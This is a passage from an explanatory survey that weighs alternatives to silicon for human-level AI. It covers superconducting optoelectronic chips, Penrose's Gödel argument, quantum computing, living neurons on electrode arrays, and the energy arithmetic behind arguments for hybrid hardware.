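The group first built the parts separately. It linked silicon light sources to superconducting detectors, made an amplifier that could drive such a source, and used two layers of waveguides to connect ten inputs to ten outputs. In *Demonstration of Superconducting Optoelectronic Single-Photon Synapses*, Khan, Primavera and colleagues (2022) then put detectors and Josephson junctions on the same chip for the first time.

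Their synapses responded to more than 10 million pulses a second. Adjusting the weight changed the response by a factor of at least 28, and the effect of a pulse lasted from 270 nanoseconds to 6 milliseconds, depending on the version of the synapse. Each event took about 33 × 10^-18 joules before cooling, not far above the 20 × 10^-18 joules that *Superconducting optoelectronic circuits for neuromorphic computing* (2016) had predicted. If cooling multiplies the energy by 500, the total is 0.017 pJ. However, the light came from a laser outside the chip, and the team tested each synapse separately. Each synapse also covered 0.32 to 0.52 square millimetres, several hundred times the area of the projected version, which is 30 micrometres square, though the team had made no effort to save space. Even at the projected size, a wafer with a million neurons would need about eight layers of superconducting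 circuits, whereas other laboratories have stacked two layers of junctions.

Shainline left NIST in October 2024 to found the company Great Sky, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Jeff Shainline*. He reports in *Superconductors and Light Will Transform AI* (Shainline 2026) that the company's first design sorted up to 10 million small images a second and its second classified more than a million spoken words a minute. The third is a reprogrammable chip with 1,008 adjustable parameters. A trillion-weight model would need about a billion of these chips.

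In October 2026 the company's largest chip so far analysed recorded measurements from an experimental fusion reactor in San Diego. The hot gas in such a reactor can become unstable very quickly, so a controller has to react fast. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *First-of-a-Kind Super Intelligence Chips Successfully Analyze Fusion Plasmas* (2026) reports that the chip kept up with a million samples a second while classifying anomalies and predicting disruptions. It has not yet controlled a reactor. The task suits the technology because the network can be small and speed matters more than the cost of a refrigerator.

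Great Sky makes much larger claims about video, saying its approach can process over 60 million frames a second, compared with 30 or fewer for a typical model on a GPU. But 30 frames a second is a normal speed for video, so a GPU processing video from one camera doesn't need to run faster. The figures also don't show that the models interpret the images equally well.

The full design requires transistors and light sources on the same wafer as the superconducting circuits. On 1 December 2026, Great Sky and imec announced that they would build proof-of-concept chips that join superconducting circuits to CMOS, a combination nobody has achieved at this scale, according to Photonics Online's *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips*.

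Shainline expects systems with 100 million parameters in about three years, a hundred-thousandfold increase, and eventually 40 billion parameters on one wafer. At that density, 10^14 weights would need 2,500 wafers instead of 100,000. He estimates that a refrigerator for 10 trillion parameters would cost about $6 million, a fifth of the system's equipment cost, so cooling would not make the machine unaffordable. Fitting in the weights looks harder, because a 300-millimetre wafer with 40 billion weights has less than 2 square micrometres for each, and the thousand-level memory loop alone covers 25. The company would need to stack more than a dozen layers of loops or make the loops much smaller, which might be possible with fewer levels.

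## Quantum computers and living neurons

Computers built from magnets, light or superconductors would do the same kinds of computation as silicon, but faster or with less energy. The mathematician Roger Penrose argues that no such machine could match people, because human understanding isn't computation. Companies that grow neurons on chips claim only that living cells learn from less experience and use less energy than electronics.

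### Penrose's argument

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of formal rules covering basic arithmetic can prove every truth of arithmetic. For any such set F, he showed how to write a statement G(F) that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F is consistent, it can't prove G(F), so G(F) is true. Penrose built on this theorem in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994):

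1. Suppose some computation F produces everything that mathematicians can establish beyond doubt.
2. Mathematicians trust their own methods. If they learned that F described those methods, they would know that F was consistent and that G(F) was true.
3. F can't prove G(F), so it leaves out something mathematicians can establish. The supposition was wrong, and mathematical insight is not computable.
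4. The brain produces this insight by physical processes, so at least one of those processes is not computable.
5. Known physics is computable, apart from random events, so the process must belong to physics that nobody has discovered yet.

Penrose looks for the missing physics where quantum theory meets gravity. A quantum object can be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as being here and being there. He proposes that gravity ends a superposition of two arrangements of mass after a time of about

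τ ≈ ħ ÷ E,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E is the gravitational energy of the difference between the arrangements. The outcome, in his view, is neither random nor computable. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, suggested that this happens in microtubules, hollow protein cylinders 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape.

An ordinary quantum computer would not meet Penrose's requirement. Conventional computers can simulate any quantum computer, though sometimes extremely slowly, so both can compute the same things.

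### Whether mathematical insight is computable

Logicians, including Hilary Putnam, have mostly objected to the second step. Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove that much too. People have an advantage over F only if they know that F is consistent. A program that described a mathematician's brain might be far too complicated for anyone to tell whether it is consistent. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded that people could be machines that cannot discover their own program.

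Mathematicians also make mistakes. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that his argument concerns what they would accept after careful checking. But a mathematician who eventually corrects every error is an idealisation, and human-level AI only has to match real mathematicians.

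The AI model that found a proof about 3SUM in 2026 ran on ordinary chips, but its success doesn't refute Penrose's conclusion. A program that tried every string of symbols in turn would eventually find any proof that exists under fixed rules, and Penrose never denied this. It is now very difficult to believe that finding a hard proof in practice takes some insight that machines lack, though this was a reasonable view before, since trying every string would take absurdly long. Penrose's argument requires a truth that people can reliably recognise and no program can reach. Everyday mathematics offers no clear example, since nearly all of it follows from one standard set of axioms. A program can even add "F is consistent" to its axioms, prove G(F), and repeat the step with the enlarged system.

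### How long quantum states last in the brain

The proposal also needs superpositions in the brain to survive until gravity ends them. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly their surroundings would destroy them, a process called decoherence. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would therefore have a million ions both inside and outside. A single collision with a water molecule or another ion is enough to give away where an ion is, which ends the superposition. Each ion has such a collision roughly every 10^-14 seconds, so for the whole neuron the time is

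10^-14 ÷ 10^6 = 10^-20 seconds.

Firing takes at least 10^-4 seconds, 10^16 times as long.

For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink, an electrical disturbance that travels along the tube and carries the charge of about 1,000 electrons. The nearest ion outside the tube would destroy a superposition of two kink positions in about 10^-13 seconds, far less than the 5 × 10^-7 seconds the kink takes to travel along even a short tube.

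Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that their theory doesn't involve the kinks he had modelled. According to *Quantum Models of Mind*, they accept his result for whole neurons. With their own inputs, they get 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds for microtubules. If the cell's protein gel also keeps the surrounding water ordered, they think the time could reach 10^-2 to 10^-1 seconds, long enough to matter for thought. *Quantum Models of Mind* calculates much shorter times: 10^-9 seconds for a microtubule disturbed by ions and 10^-16 seconds for one disturbed by molecules with unevenly spread charge.

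These estimates for the same structure differ by a factor of up to 10^15, so they depend mostly on their assumptions. The longest times require special conditions around the microtubule, and *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) calls large-scale coherence in the brain "very implausible". Even coherence lasting a tenth of a second would only make quantum computation possible. Researchers would still have to show that microtubules compute something, that the result affects when neurons fire, and that no ordinary computer could produce it.

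### Quantum computers for neural networks

Quantum computers might be useful for AI even if the brain is an ordinary classical machine. Their basic unit, the qubit, can be in a superposition of 0 and 1, and describing n qubits takes 2^n numbers. For 40 qubits that is about 1.1 × 10^12 numbers, so in principle they could hold a trillion weights. But measuring them gives only 40 bits and destroys the state. Loading a trillion arbitrary weights takes on the order of a trillion operations, and the machine would have to reload them after each measurement. A conventional chip needs only about two trillion operations to process a whole token. Quantum operations are also linear, so the non-linear function in each artificial neuron needs extra measurements or extra qubits.

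Some problems do have faster quantum methods. Grover's algorithm finds one item among N in about √N steps, which could help with searching for a proof or a plan. Suppose that checking one candidate takes 1,000 operations, that a GPU does 10^15 operations a second, and that a future quantum computer does 10^5. The GPU checks 10^12 candidates a second and the quantum computer 100. They finish together when

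N ÷ 10^12 = √N ÷ 100, so √N = 10^10,

and by then both have been running for about three years. The quantum computer wins only on longer searches, and a second GPU would push the crossover further away.

Existing quantum computers make far too many errors to run a language model. At the start of 2026, one of the most accurate was Quantinuum's Helios, which had 98 qubits and made an error in about one of every 1,300 two-qubit operations. It could do 1,000 such operations without an error a little less than half the time. An error rate a thousand times lower would allow about a million operations with the same odds, but a language model does trillions per token. Error correction can lower the rate by spreading one reliable qubit over many unreliable ones. In 2024 Google used 101 qubits to make one such qubit, which still failed about once in 700 correction cycles. Quantum computers are more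 likely to help AI indirectly, for instance by simulating molecules to find better chip materials, than by running the models.

### Teaching neurons to play Pong

Living neurons have the opposite problem. They can certainly support human intelligence, but they are hard to program. Nobody can set the strength of each synapse in a dish. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unconventional hardware for neural networks, points out that physical materials don't supply the error signals that ordinary training sends back through a network. Experimenters therefore grow the neurons on an array of electrodes that deliver small electrical pulses and pick up the neurons' spikes, and try to make the cells reorganise themselves.

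Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, put about a million mouse or human cells on a chip with some 26,000 electrodes and connected the chip to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's height, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 a second as the ball approached the paddle. Spikes in one set of regions moved the paddle up, and spikes in another moved it down. After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the cells received random pulses for four seconds. This design was based on a theory that nervous systems act to make their inputs more predictable, so the cells should change their activity to avoid the random pulses.

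The team compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the last fifteen. Rallies became longer with both mouse and human cells, but not when the dish held only nutrient fluid, when the cells got no information about the ball, or when random noise moved the paddle. In a second experiment, cells that got information about the ball but no feedback did not improve either. This is good evidence that feedback changed the cells' behaviour.

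The effect was moderate to large by statistical standards. Dividing the reported test statistics by the square root of the number of sessions gives an improvement of roughly 0.9 standard deviations for human cells and 0.6 for mouse cells. Both figures treat sessions as independent, although the 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures. The human cells also started worse than the fluid-only controls. Even after improving, the cells played poorly. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a culture got through about 69 rallies in 20 minutes. That is one every 17 seconds, including eight seconds of feedback and a pause. The cells also seemed to start learning afresh in each session.

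The word "sentience" in the title drew the most criticism. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), 30 researchers disputed that the cells had shown either intelligence or sentience. The team replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) that it had used the word in a narrow technical sense. The original paper defines sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a definition that does not refer to feelings. Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at Edinburgh, praised the experiment in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study* (2022) but described what the cells did as simple circuit responses.

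Khajehnejad and colleagues later found that the cultures did better than three standard learning programs, but they limited each program to 70 rallies, while such programs usually train on many thousands. In one version, the programs received only the changes in the positions of the ball and paddle between frames, not the positions themselves. The comparison suggests that neurons can learn something from very little experience, but not that they can learn to play well.

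### Neurons for sale

Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind the Pong experiment, now sells a desktop unit called the CL1, which keeps neurons alive on a chip. It costs $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026), and customers can also rent access over the internet. In August 2026 a rack of 20 units began running at the National University of Singapore. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) gives about 200,000 neurons per unit, or 4 million in the rack. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 16 million for the rack, which would mean 800,000 per unit.

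The lower figure fits the most careful study of the CL1. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) placed up to 200,000 neurons on each chip and had 26 cultures steer a simulated animal towards food on a 6 × 6 grid. The cells received one of three signals, depending on whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, ahead, or to the right or behind. The correct responses were to turn left, go forward and turn right, respectively. The team tried 1,296 ways of encoding the signals over about 4,000 hours. With the best 1 per cent of these, the share of correct responses rose from 39 to 53 per cent over five short episodes. Guessing would give 33 per cent. Chips without cells showed no such rise.

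Picking the best settings afterwards exaggerates the result somewhat. For the best 10 per cent, the rise was only from 35 to 42 per cent. The cultures scored up to 1.25 times as high as a learning program given the same amount of practice, and the program needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up. With up to 1,000 episodes, the program did much better. A programmer could solve the task perfectly with a three-line rule.

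More ambitious demonstrations followed in October 2026. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that linking 15 units improved their performance on learning tasks. *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) describes a robot controlled by cultured neurons.

Other groups use organoids, small balls of brain tissue that grow from stem cells and have more of the brain's three-dimensional structure. In 2025 Dowlette-Mary Alam El Din and colleagues found that the connections in human organoids strengthen or weaken after stimulation, a basic requirement for learning. In 2026 Ash Robbins and colleagues reported that mouse organoids got better at balancing a simulated pole on a moving cart. A conventional learning program chose which neurons to stimulate after each failure, so the training relied partly on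 silicon hardware. Organoids have no blood vessels, so the cells in the middle of a large one die from lack of oxygen.

### Dishes and brains

| System | Neurons | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| CL1 | about 200,000 | up to six months |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | about two months |
| Human brain | 86 billion | decades |

A CL1 has more neurons than a fruit fly, but the fly can navigate, court and land on a ceiling, so the number of neurons is not the dish's main limitation. Evolution and development wire a fly's brain for these tasks, while neurons in a dish connect more or less at random. The neurons in a dish also have few channels to the outside. The chips that Zhou and colleagues used have 60 electrodes, one for every 3,300 neurons.

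Matching the brain's number of neurons would take 430,000 CL1 units and cost $15 billion. Zhou and colleagues measured a median power of 22.7 watts per unit, more than a whole brain uses, so together the units would draw almost 10 megawatts. Nearly all of that power runs the pumps, heaters and electronics, which could serve many more cells in a larger vessel. No one has yet reproduced the brain's efficiency outside a body, and Nexithon Technologies notes that no one has published a benchmark for the CL1's energy savings.

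The short lifetime is harder to overcome. The cells need about three months to mature before experiments start, and people take two decades or more to educate. If a culture died after six months, its owner would have to teach a new one from the beginning, because nobody can read out a culture's synapses and copy them into a new dish.

### Intelligence and consciousness

Some arguments that the material matters are only about consciousness. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer simulating a mind doesn't understand anything, just as a computer simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, so a conventional computer would have almost none even if it behaved exactly like a person. Under both views, silicon might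 never be conscious, but it could still do every intellectual task that people do.

Penrose argues that conscious understanding lets people recognise truths that no computer program can. If he is right, ordinary computers will fail at some task that people can do, so his argument is relevant to human-level AI and can be tested, at least in principle.

*What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* considers whether living neural tissue could have experiences. Such tissue might conceivably have them even if it couldn't do any useful work. If organoids could suffer, that would be a reason not to build computers from them, however well they performed.

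## Whether one technology could suffice

No alternative to standard silicon has run a leading AI model, and every alternative is weak at something a human-level machine needs. The table compares the technologies on five such needs. "Shown" means somebody has measured the function in hardware, even if only in a small prototype. "Projected" means the evidence is a calculation or a simulation, and "missing" means the technology would have to rely on another technology for the function.

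| Technology | Dense memory | Cheap arithmetic | Long-distance signals | Repeated rewriting | Manufacture at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard silicon, with DRAM and flash | Shown | Shown | Shown, but costly in energy | Shown | Shown |
| Neuromorphic silicon | Missing | Shown | Shown, over wires | Shown | Shown, in small numbers |
| Oxide and phase-change devices | Shown, but only for storage | Shown | Missing | Shown, but devices wear out | Shown for one-bit memory |
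| Molecular devices | Projected | Projected | Missing | Shown | Missing |
| Magnetic devices | Shown, at a fiftieth of flash's density | Shown for one-bit numbers | Missing | Shown | Shown for memory |
| Light | Projected, for fixed weights | Shown, but less efficient than a GPU | Shown | Missing | Shown for links |
| Superconductors with light | Projected | Shown in single synapses | Projected | Shown for about 1,000 weights | Missing |
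| Living neurons | Shown in brains | Shown in brains | Shown in brains | Shown weakly in dishes | Missing |

Quantum computers would have "missing" in nearly every column, since they make too many errors to run a large network at all.

In 2020 Markovic and colleagues published a similar comparison, in which only silicon had chips that ran neural networks. The smallest possible synapse they listed was 10 nanometres across for magnetic devices, 20 nanometres for superconducting ones and a micrometre for optical ones. These are sizes of bare devices, and comparing them favours technologies that nobody has yet built into a system. For example, the superconducting synapses that later worked with single photons covered at least 0.32 square millimetres, about 800 million times the area of a 20-nanometre square.

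Mehonic and colleagues instead compared how mature the technologies were. Among the newer devices, only phase-change and oxide memories had been built into chips with several computing cores by 2024, and none of those chips ran a whole network without help. Ferroelectric and magnetic devices had reached only small arrays.

### The argument for a hybrid

The usual argument that no single technology is enough has two premises:

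1. A human-level machine needs dense memory, cheap arithmetic, long-distance communication, repeated rewriting and affordable manufacture.
2. No device is good at all of these.

It concludes that the machine must combine several technologies.

The first premise is roughly right, but how much of each function the machine needs depends on the others. At the density of flash, 59 terabytes (the lower estimate for the brain's synapses) would fit on a square 13 centimetres across, and ordinary wires would probably be adequate over that distance. In magnetic memory the square would be about 90 centimetres across, and using light instead of wires would save far more energy. The memory must be rewritable only if the machine has to learn while in use.

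Good evidence supports the second premise, even within a single function. A chip that runs finished models needs weights that hold their values for years, while a chip that trains models needs weights that can change often and in even steps. Mehonic and colleagues expect the two kinds of chip to need different materials.

Ordinary memory has a similar trade-off between capacity and energy. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) simulated a GPU with three kinds of DRAM of equal bandwidth. The stacked memory used on today's accelerators took the least energy per bit and was the best choice when each user got more than 20 tokens a second. Below that speed, cheaper memory with three times the capacity produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule, because it had room for larger batches. Below 6 tokens a second, a still larger and less efficient memory did best.

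But the conclusion doesn't follow, because "good at" can mean either "the best available" or "good enough". Silicon may be second best at several of these functions, yet it performs all of them, and AI systems that run on it already do much of the intellectual work that people do. The premises support the weaker conclusion that a hybrid could do the same work with less energy or in less space.

### Three meanings of "one technology"

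If "one technology" means one type of device, today's computers already use more than one. A data centre full of GPUs combines logic circuits, several kinds of memory and optical links. The brain also combines different types of device, since synapses and axons work by different mechanisms. So the claim that human-level AI needs a hybrid of devices is true, but it isn't a reason to prefer any new technology to a GPU.

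"One technology" can also mean one manufacturing platform, on which a factory builds all the parts together. The brain meets this definition because all its parts grow from cells. Silicon comes close, since factories can already add magnetic, oxide and phase-change memories in a chip's upper layers after making the transistors. Katti and colleagues describe an ideal chip of this kind, with ordinary processors at the bottom, memory close to computing units in the middle, and arrays that compute in memory at the top.

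Stacking conventional memory on a processor would already help. Karfakis and colleagues simulated chips the size of an A100 with DRAM stacked directly on top. A 250-watt version with newer logic generated text 2.06 times as fast as the 400-watt A100 and trained a model 1.47 times as fast. Per watt, it did 3.3 times as much text generation and 2.4 times as much training. With the A100's older logic, the stacked memory still made text generation 1.85 times as fast, but training only 1.17 times as fast. The researchers limited the power to 250 watts because the heat of such a stack is an unsolved problem.

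Light and superconductors fit the platform less well, mainly because silicon is a poor light source.

A third meaning of "one technology" is a single computer architecture for every task. Joksas and colleagues think general-purpose computing will stay digital, while analog chips take over work that must be fast, local and low-power. Mehonic and colleagues also doubt that one architecture will be best for everything. One architecture could still be adequate for everything, and a cluster of GPUs is the obvious candidate.

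A computer's organisation also doesn't depend on exotic devices. Mehonic and colleagues report chips that compute inside arrays of ordinary SRAM and do more than 100 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, several times what a Rubin GPU does at its peak. Their disadvantage, as with neuromorphic chips, is that SRAM cells are large. According to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a bit of SRAM also costs more than 20 times as much as a bit of DRAM.

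### Why improving one function is not enough

Suppose a function accounts for a share s of a machine's energy, and a new device performs it with k times less energy. The machine then uses

1 − s + s/k

of what it used before. If arithmetic takes 10 per cent of the energy and becomes 1,000 times cheaper, the result is 0.9 + 0.0001 = 0.9001, a saving of just under 10 per cent. Even free arithmetic would save no more than 10 per cent. To make the whole machine 100 times as efficient, engineers would have to improve every function that uses more than 1 per cent of the energy.

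The shares in a real GPU depend on how many requests it serves at once. Karfakis and colleagues use figures for the A100 of 0.70 pJ per 16-bit operation and about 105 pJ for each byte fetched from memory. A multiplication and an addition therefore take 1.4 pJ, and fetching the 16-bit weight takes 210 pJ, which a batch of b requests can share:

energy per weight and request = 1.4 + 210/b

| Requests in the batch | Energy per weight and request | Saved if arithmetic becomes 1,000 times cheaper | Saved if fetching becomes 1,000 times cheaper |
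|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 211 pJ | 0.7% | 99% |
| 17 | 13.7 pJ | 10% | 90% |
| 150 | 2.8 pJ | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 pJ | 87% | 13% |

A technology that only makes arithmetic more efficient, such as an optical processor that still fetches its weights from DRAM, is almost worthless for a robot with one user but could be valuable in a data centre with very large batches. The reverse is true of in-memory computing.

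*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.52 pJ per operation and 11.68 pJ per bit for the newer H100, which gives nearly the same shares. This is not an independent check, because both sets of figures come from measurements by Antepara and colleagues. However, measurements of whole requests in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) are consistent with these shares. Generating the answer, which is limited by memory, used nearly all the energy, and reading the prompt used very little.

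Better memory chips alone would save at most about a third of the energy used to fetch data. An A100 uses 13.1 pJ to fetch each bit, of which 4.6 pJ goes into the memory and its link to the processor and 8.5 pJ goes into moving the bit around inside the GPU. To save more, the designer would also have to bring the memory closer to the arithmetic units.

The simple sum leaves out some uses of energy, including idle power, attention and padding. The A100's arithmetic units work on blocks of a fixed size, so with a small batch they fill most of each block with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that this padding can multiply the arithmetic by 64, and that the wasted work can reach a fifth of the energy used above idle power. Arithmetic that used less energy would save some of that, but so would units that handle smaller blocks.

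Another weakness is that the shares change when engineers adapt the system to a new part. Karfakis and colleagues simulated clusters in which they doubled the memory capacity, the memory bandwidth or the arithmetic speed, one at a time. With everything else unchanged, none of these improvements saved more than 6 per cent of the energy. When they also chose new batch sizes and new ways of dividing the model among the GPUs, the savings rose to as much as 31 per cent. The largest saving in text generation came from faster arithmetic, because it allowed larger batches without making users wait longer. One improvement can therefore save more than its share suggests, but 31 per cent is far below the hundredfold or thousandfold gains that single devices seem to offer.

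Hybrids have to pass the same test, because their parts must exchange signals. Adding a better device to a machine helps only if the connections to it are also efficient. In both Lightmatter's photonic processor and the Bangalore group's projected molecular chip, the supporting electronics use about 95 per cent or more of the energy. Mehonic and colleagues also warn that very fast analog cores would produce results faster than the digital circuits beside them could handle.

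### The Dimensionality Gap

*The Dimensionality Gap*, a preprint from March 2026, argues mathematically for a hybrid machine that combines stacked neuromorphic chips with optical links. It derives three barriers to emulating a brain on flat, conventional silicon, but all three calculations have problems.

The barrier to communication comes from geometry. If a network of N neurons fills a volume, the number of connections that can cross its middle grows as N^(2/3). On a flat chip it grows only as N^(1/2), so the flat chip falls behind by a factor of N^(1/6). For the brain's 86 billion neurons this is

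(8.6 × 10^10)^(1/6) ≈ 66.

The preprint gives 660. It then multiplies by 7,000 connections per neuron and gets 4.6 million extra data movements per neuron at each time step. The correct product is about 460,000. Even that isn't a real count, because scaling laws of this kind leave out constant factors. The multiplication by 7,000 is also doubtful, because it assumes that a signal must cross the chip separately for every target. A machine could instead send one message across and copy it on the far side, much as axons do when they branch near their targets.

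The barrier to bandwidth assumes that each neuron fires once a second and that each synaptic update moves 8 bytes:

8.6 × 10^10 × 1 × 7,000 × 8 = 4.8 × 10^15 bytes per second

The multiplication is correct, and the answer is about 1,400 times the bandwidth of an H100. One GPU can't supply that much, but many together can. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre had the computing power of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, and Colossus 2 now has the computing power of about 1.5 million. About 250 Rubins would match the total bandwidth of 1,400 H100s. The calculation implies 6 × 10^14 synapses, but the preprint uses 10^14 elsewhere, which would cut the required bandwidth to a sixth.

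A better point in the preprint is that a neuron's targets are scattered through memory, and GPUs read scattered data at only 1 to 10 per cent of their full bandwidth. Real brain simulations run far below their machines' peak speed. The lower bandwidth would raise the requirement to between 14,000 and 140,000 H100s, but even the higher figure would be only about a tenth of Colossus 2.

The preprint bases its energy barrier on roughly 60 pJ per operation, which it gets by dividing the H100's 700 watts by 10^13 operations a second. NVIDIA rates the chip at 1,979 × 10^12 16-bit operations a second, but that includes operations the chip skips because they involve zeros. Without them, the rate is about 10^15. The preprint's rate is therefore about 100 times too low, and the energy per operation should be about 0.7 pJ. At that energy, the arithmetic for 10^14 synaptic updates a second, with two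 operations each, would take about 140 watts instead of 6 kilowatts.

Fetching the data takes much more. With the figure that Vartziotis and colleagues use, about 93 pJ per byte, moving 8 bytes for each update takes

10^14 × 8 × 93 × 10^-12 ≈ 75,000 watts.

This is close to the bottom of the preprint's range of 60 kilowatts to 6 megawatts. The abstract gives the upper figure and the text doesn't derive it, but a calculation based on memory capacity gives a similar result. Storing 10^14 weights at 4 bytes each would take 5,000 H100s, which could draw up to 3.5 megawatts.

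The calculations still support the claim that emulating a brain on GPUs would be inefficient. The emulation would use thousands of times as much power as a brain, mostly for memory, and keeping the weights beside the computing units would eliminate much of that power use. The calculations do not show that the emulation is infeasible. The preprint describes its results as lower bounds and accepts that a large enough cluster could overcome them, though it considers 10,000 to a million GPUs impractical. AI companies have since built clusters larger than that. The preprint also acknowledges that AI systems may not need to emulate a brain, which leaves little support for the "barriers to AGI" in its title.

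The proposed machine would have a billion neurons and 10^13 connections in at least ten stacked layers, with waveguides that each carry 100 wavelengths of light. It would use at most 5 pJ per synaptic operation and 500 watts in total. Existing hardware already meets some of these targets. Hala Point has more than a billion neurons, and the best measured energies for TrueNorth and the HERMES chip are below 5 pJ. The number of connections is harder to reach. Hala Point has only 128 billion, about an eightieth of the target, and uses up to 2,600 watts. The preprint's energy target for each bit that travels as light is also low, at 0.001 to 0.01 pJ, and covers the optical switch but not the laser. If 1 per cent of the energy reached a simple room-temperature detector, each bit would take about 0.07 pJ.

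### Forecasts for hybrid hardware

Katti and colleagues expect hybrids to have the largest economic effect over the next 10 to 20 years. By hybrids they mean mainly analog and neuromorphic chips that compute in memory, made from new materials but compatible with commercial factories. They think such chips could plausibly improve energy efficiency 10- to 100-fold. They expect quantum computers to bring 10^4- to 10^6-fold gains, but only for narrow classes of problems and not before the second half of the century.

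They describe these figures as approximate, and the starting point matters. They compare with 28-nanometre silicon from 2020, which was several generations behind the best chips of that year. GPUs are also improving. If their efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, the pace that Ho and colleagues measured, it would rise

2^(10/2.7) ≈ 13-fold in 10 years and 2^(20/2.7) ≈ 170-fold in 20.

Hybrids are thus forecast to achieve roughly what GPUs would if the past GPU trend continued. They would outperform GPUs only if progress in conventional silicon slowed, as Katti and colleagues expect. Ho and colleagues put the limit for 16-bit arithmetic at about 200 times the H100's efficiency, which suggests that arithmetic still has room to improve. Memory has less room, so hybrids are more likely to outperform GPUs there.

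*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher target of making AI training and use 1,000 times more efficient within ten years, which means roughly doubling efficiency every year. The group includes researchers from Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and IBM. Their plan combines stacked memory and logic, computing in memory and optical links with smaller, better-designed models. If hardware kept improving at its past pace, it would supply a factor of 13, and better software and models would have to supply the remaining factor of about 77. The paper presents the 1,000-fold gain as a goal, not a prediction, and warns against relying on hardware alone.

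### Why silicon is hard to displace

A new device has to compete with the silicon available when it reaches the market. If GPUs keep improving at their past rate, a chip that takes eight years to develop will need almost eight times the efficiency of today's GPUs to match the GPUs of that time. Markovic and colleagues noticed the same problem in early memristor chips, which took so long to make and test that they were out of date by the time the results appeared. Chen and colleagues point out that AI models evolve over months and hardware over years, so a chip designed closely around one kind of model may arrive after engineers have moved on to another.

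Software adds to the delay. Programmers write AI models with standard tools such as PyTorch, which turn a model into instructions for a GPU with little extra work. Makers of new chips have to supply their own version of this software, which Mehonic and colleagues consider essential for wide use. Spiking chips are at a further disadvantage because the models also have to change. Researchers also choose devices based on availability. *NeuroAI and Beyond* attributes the small size of neuromorphic networks partly to the convenience of SRAM, and calls for giving academic groups access to the technology for connecting chips to DRAM.

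Analog devices also make products sold in large numbers harder to maintain. Joksas and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose makers collect data from the whole fleet and continually send out improved models. If the cars used memristors, each copy of the model would behave slightly differently, and it would be harder to update the cars or trace a fault. Wear is less of an obstacle than it once seemed. The best oxide memristors have survived 10^12 rewrites, though SRAM lasts for about 10^16.

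Saving energy may also be too small a benefit to persuade buyers. At 2023 prices, five years of electricity adds only about a tenth to the cost of an H100. A rival that did the same work without electricity would therefore cut the combined cost by about 9 per cent. If its purchase price were more than a tenth higher, it would cost more overall. Efficiency is worth more where power is scarce, for example in a battery-powered robot, or in a data centre that can't get a larger grid connection but could run more chips on the same supply if each used less power.

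For these reasons, new devices tend to enter the market as parts of silicon systems. This is how magnetic memory entered controllers and optical links entered data centres. Each had to improve one part of an existing machine and work with the rest. A device that needs new factories, new software and a new kind of AI model all at once is much harder to introduce, even if it would be better in the end.
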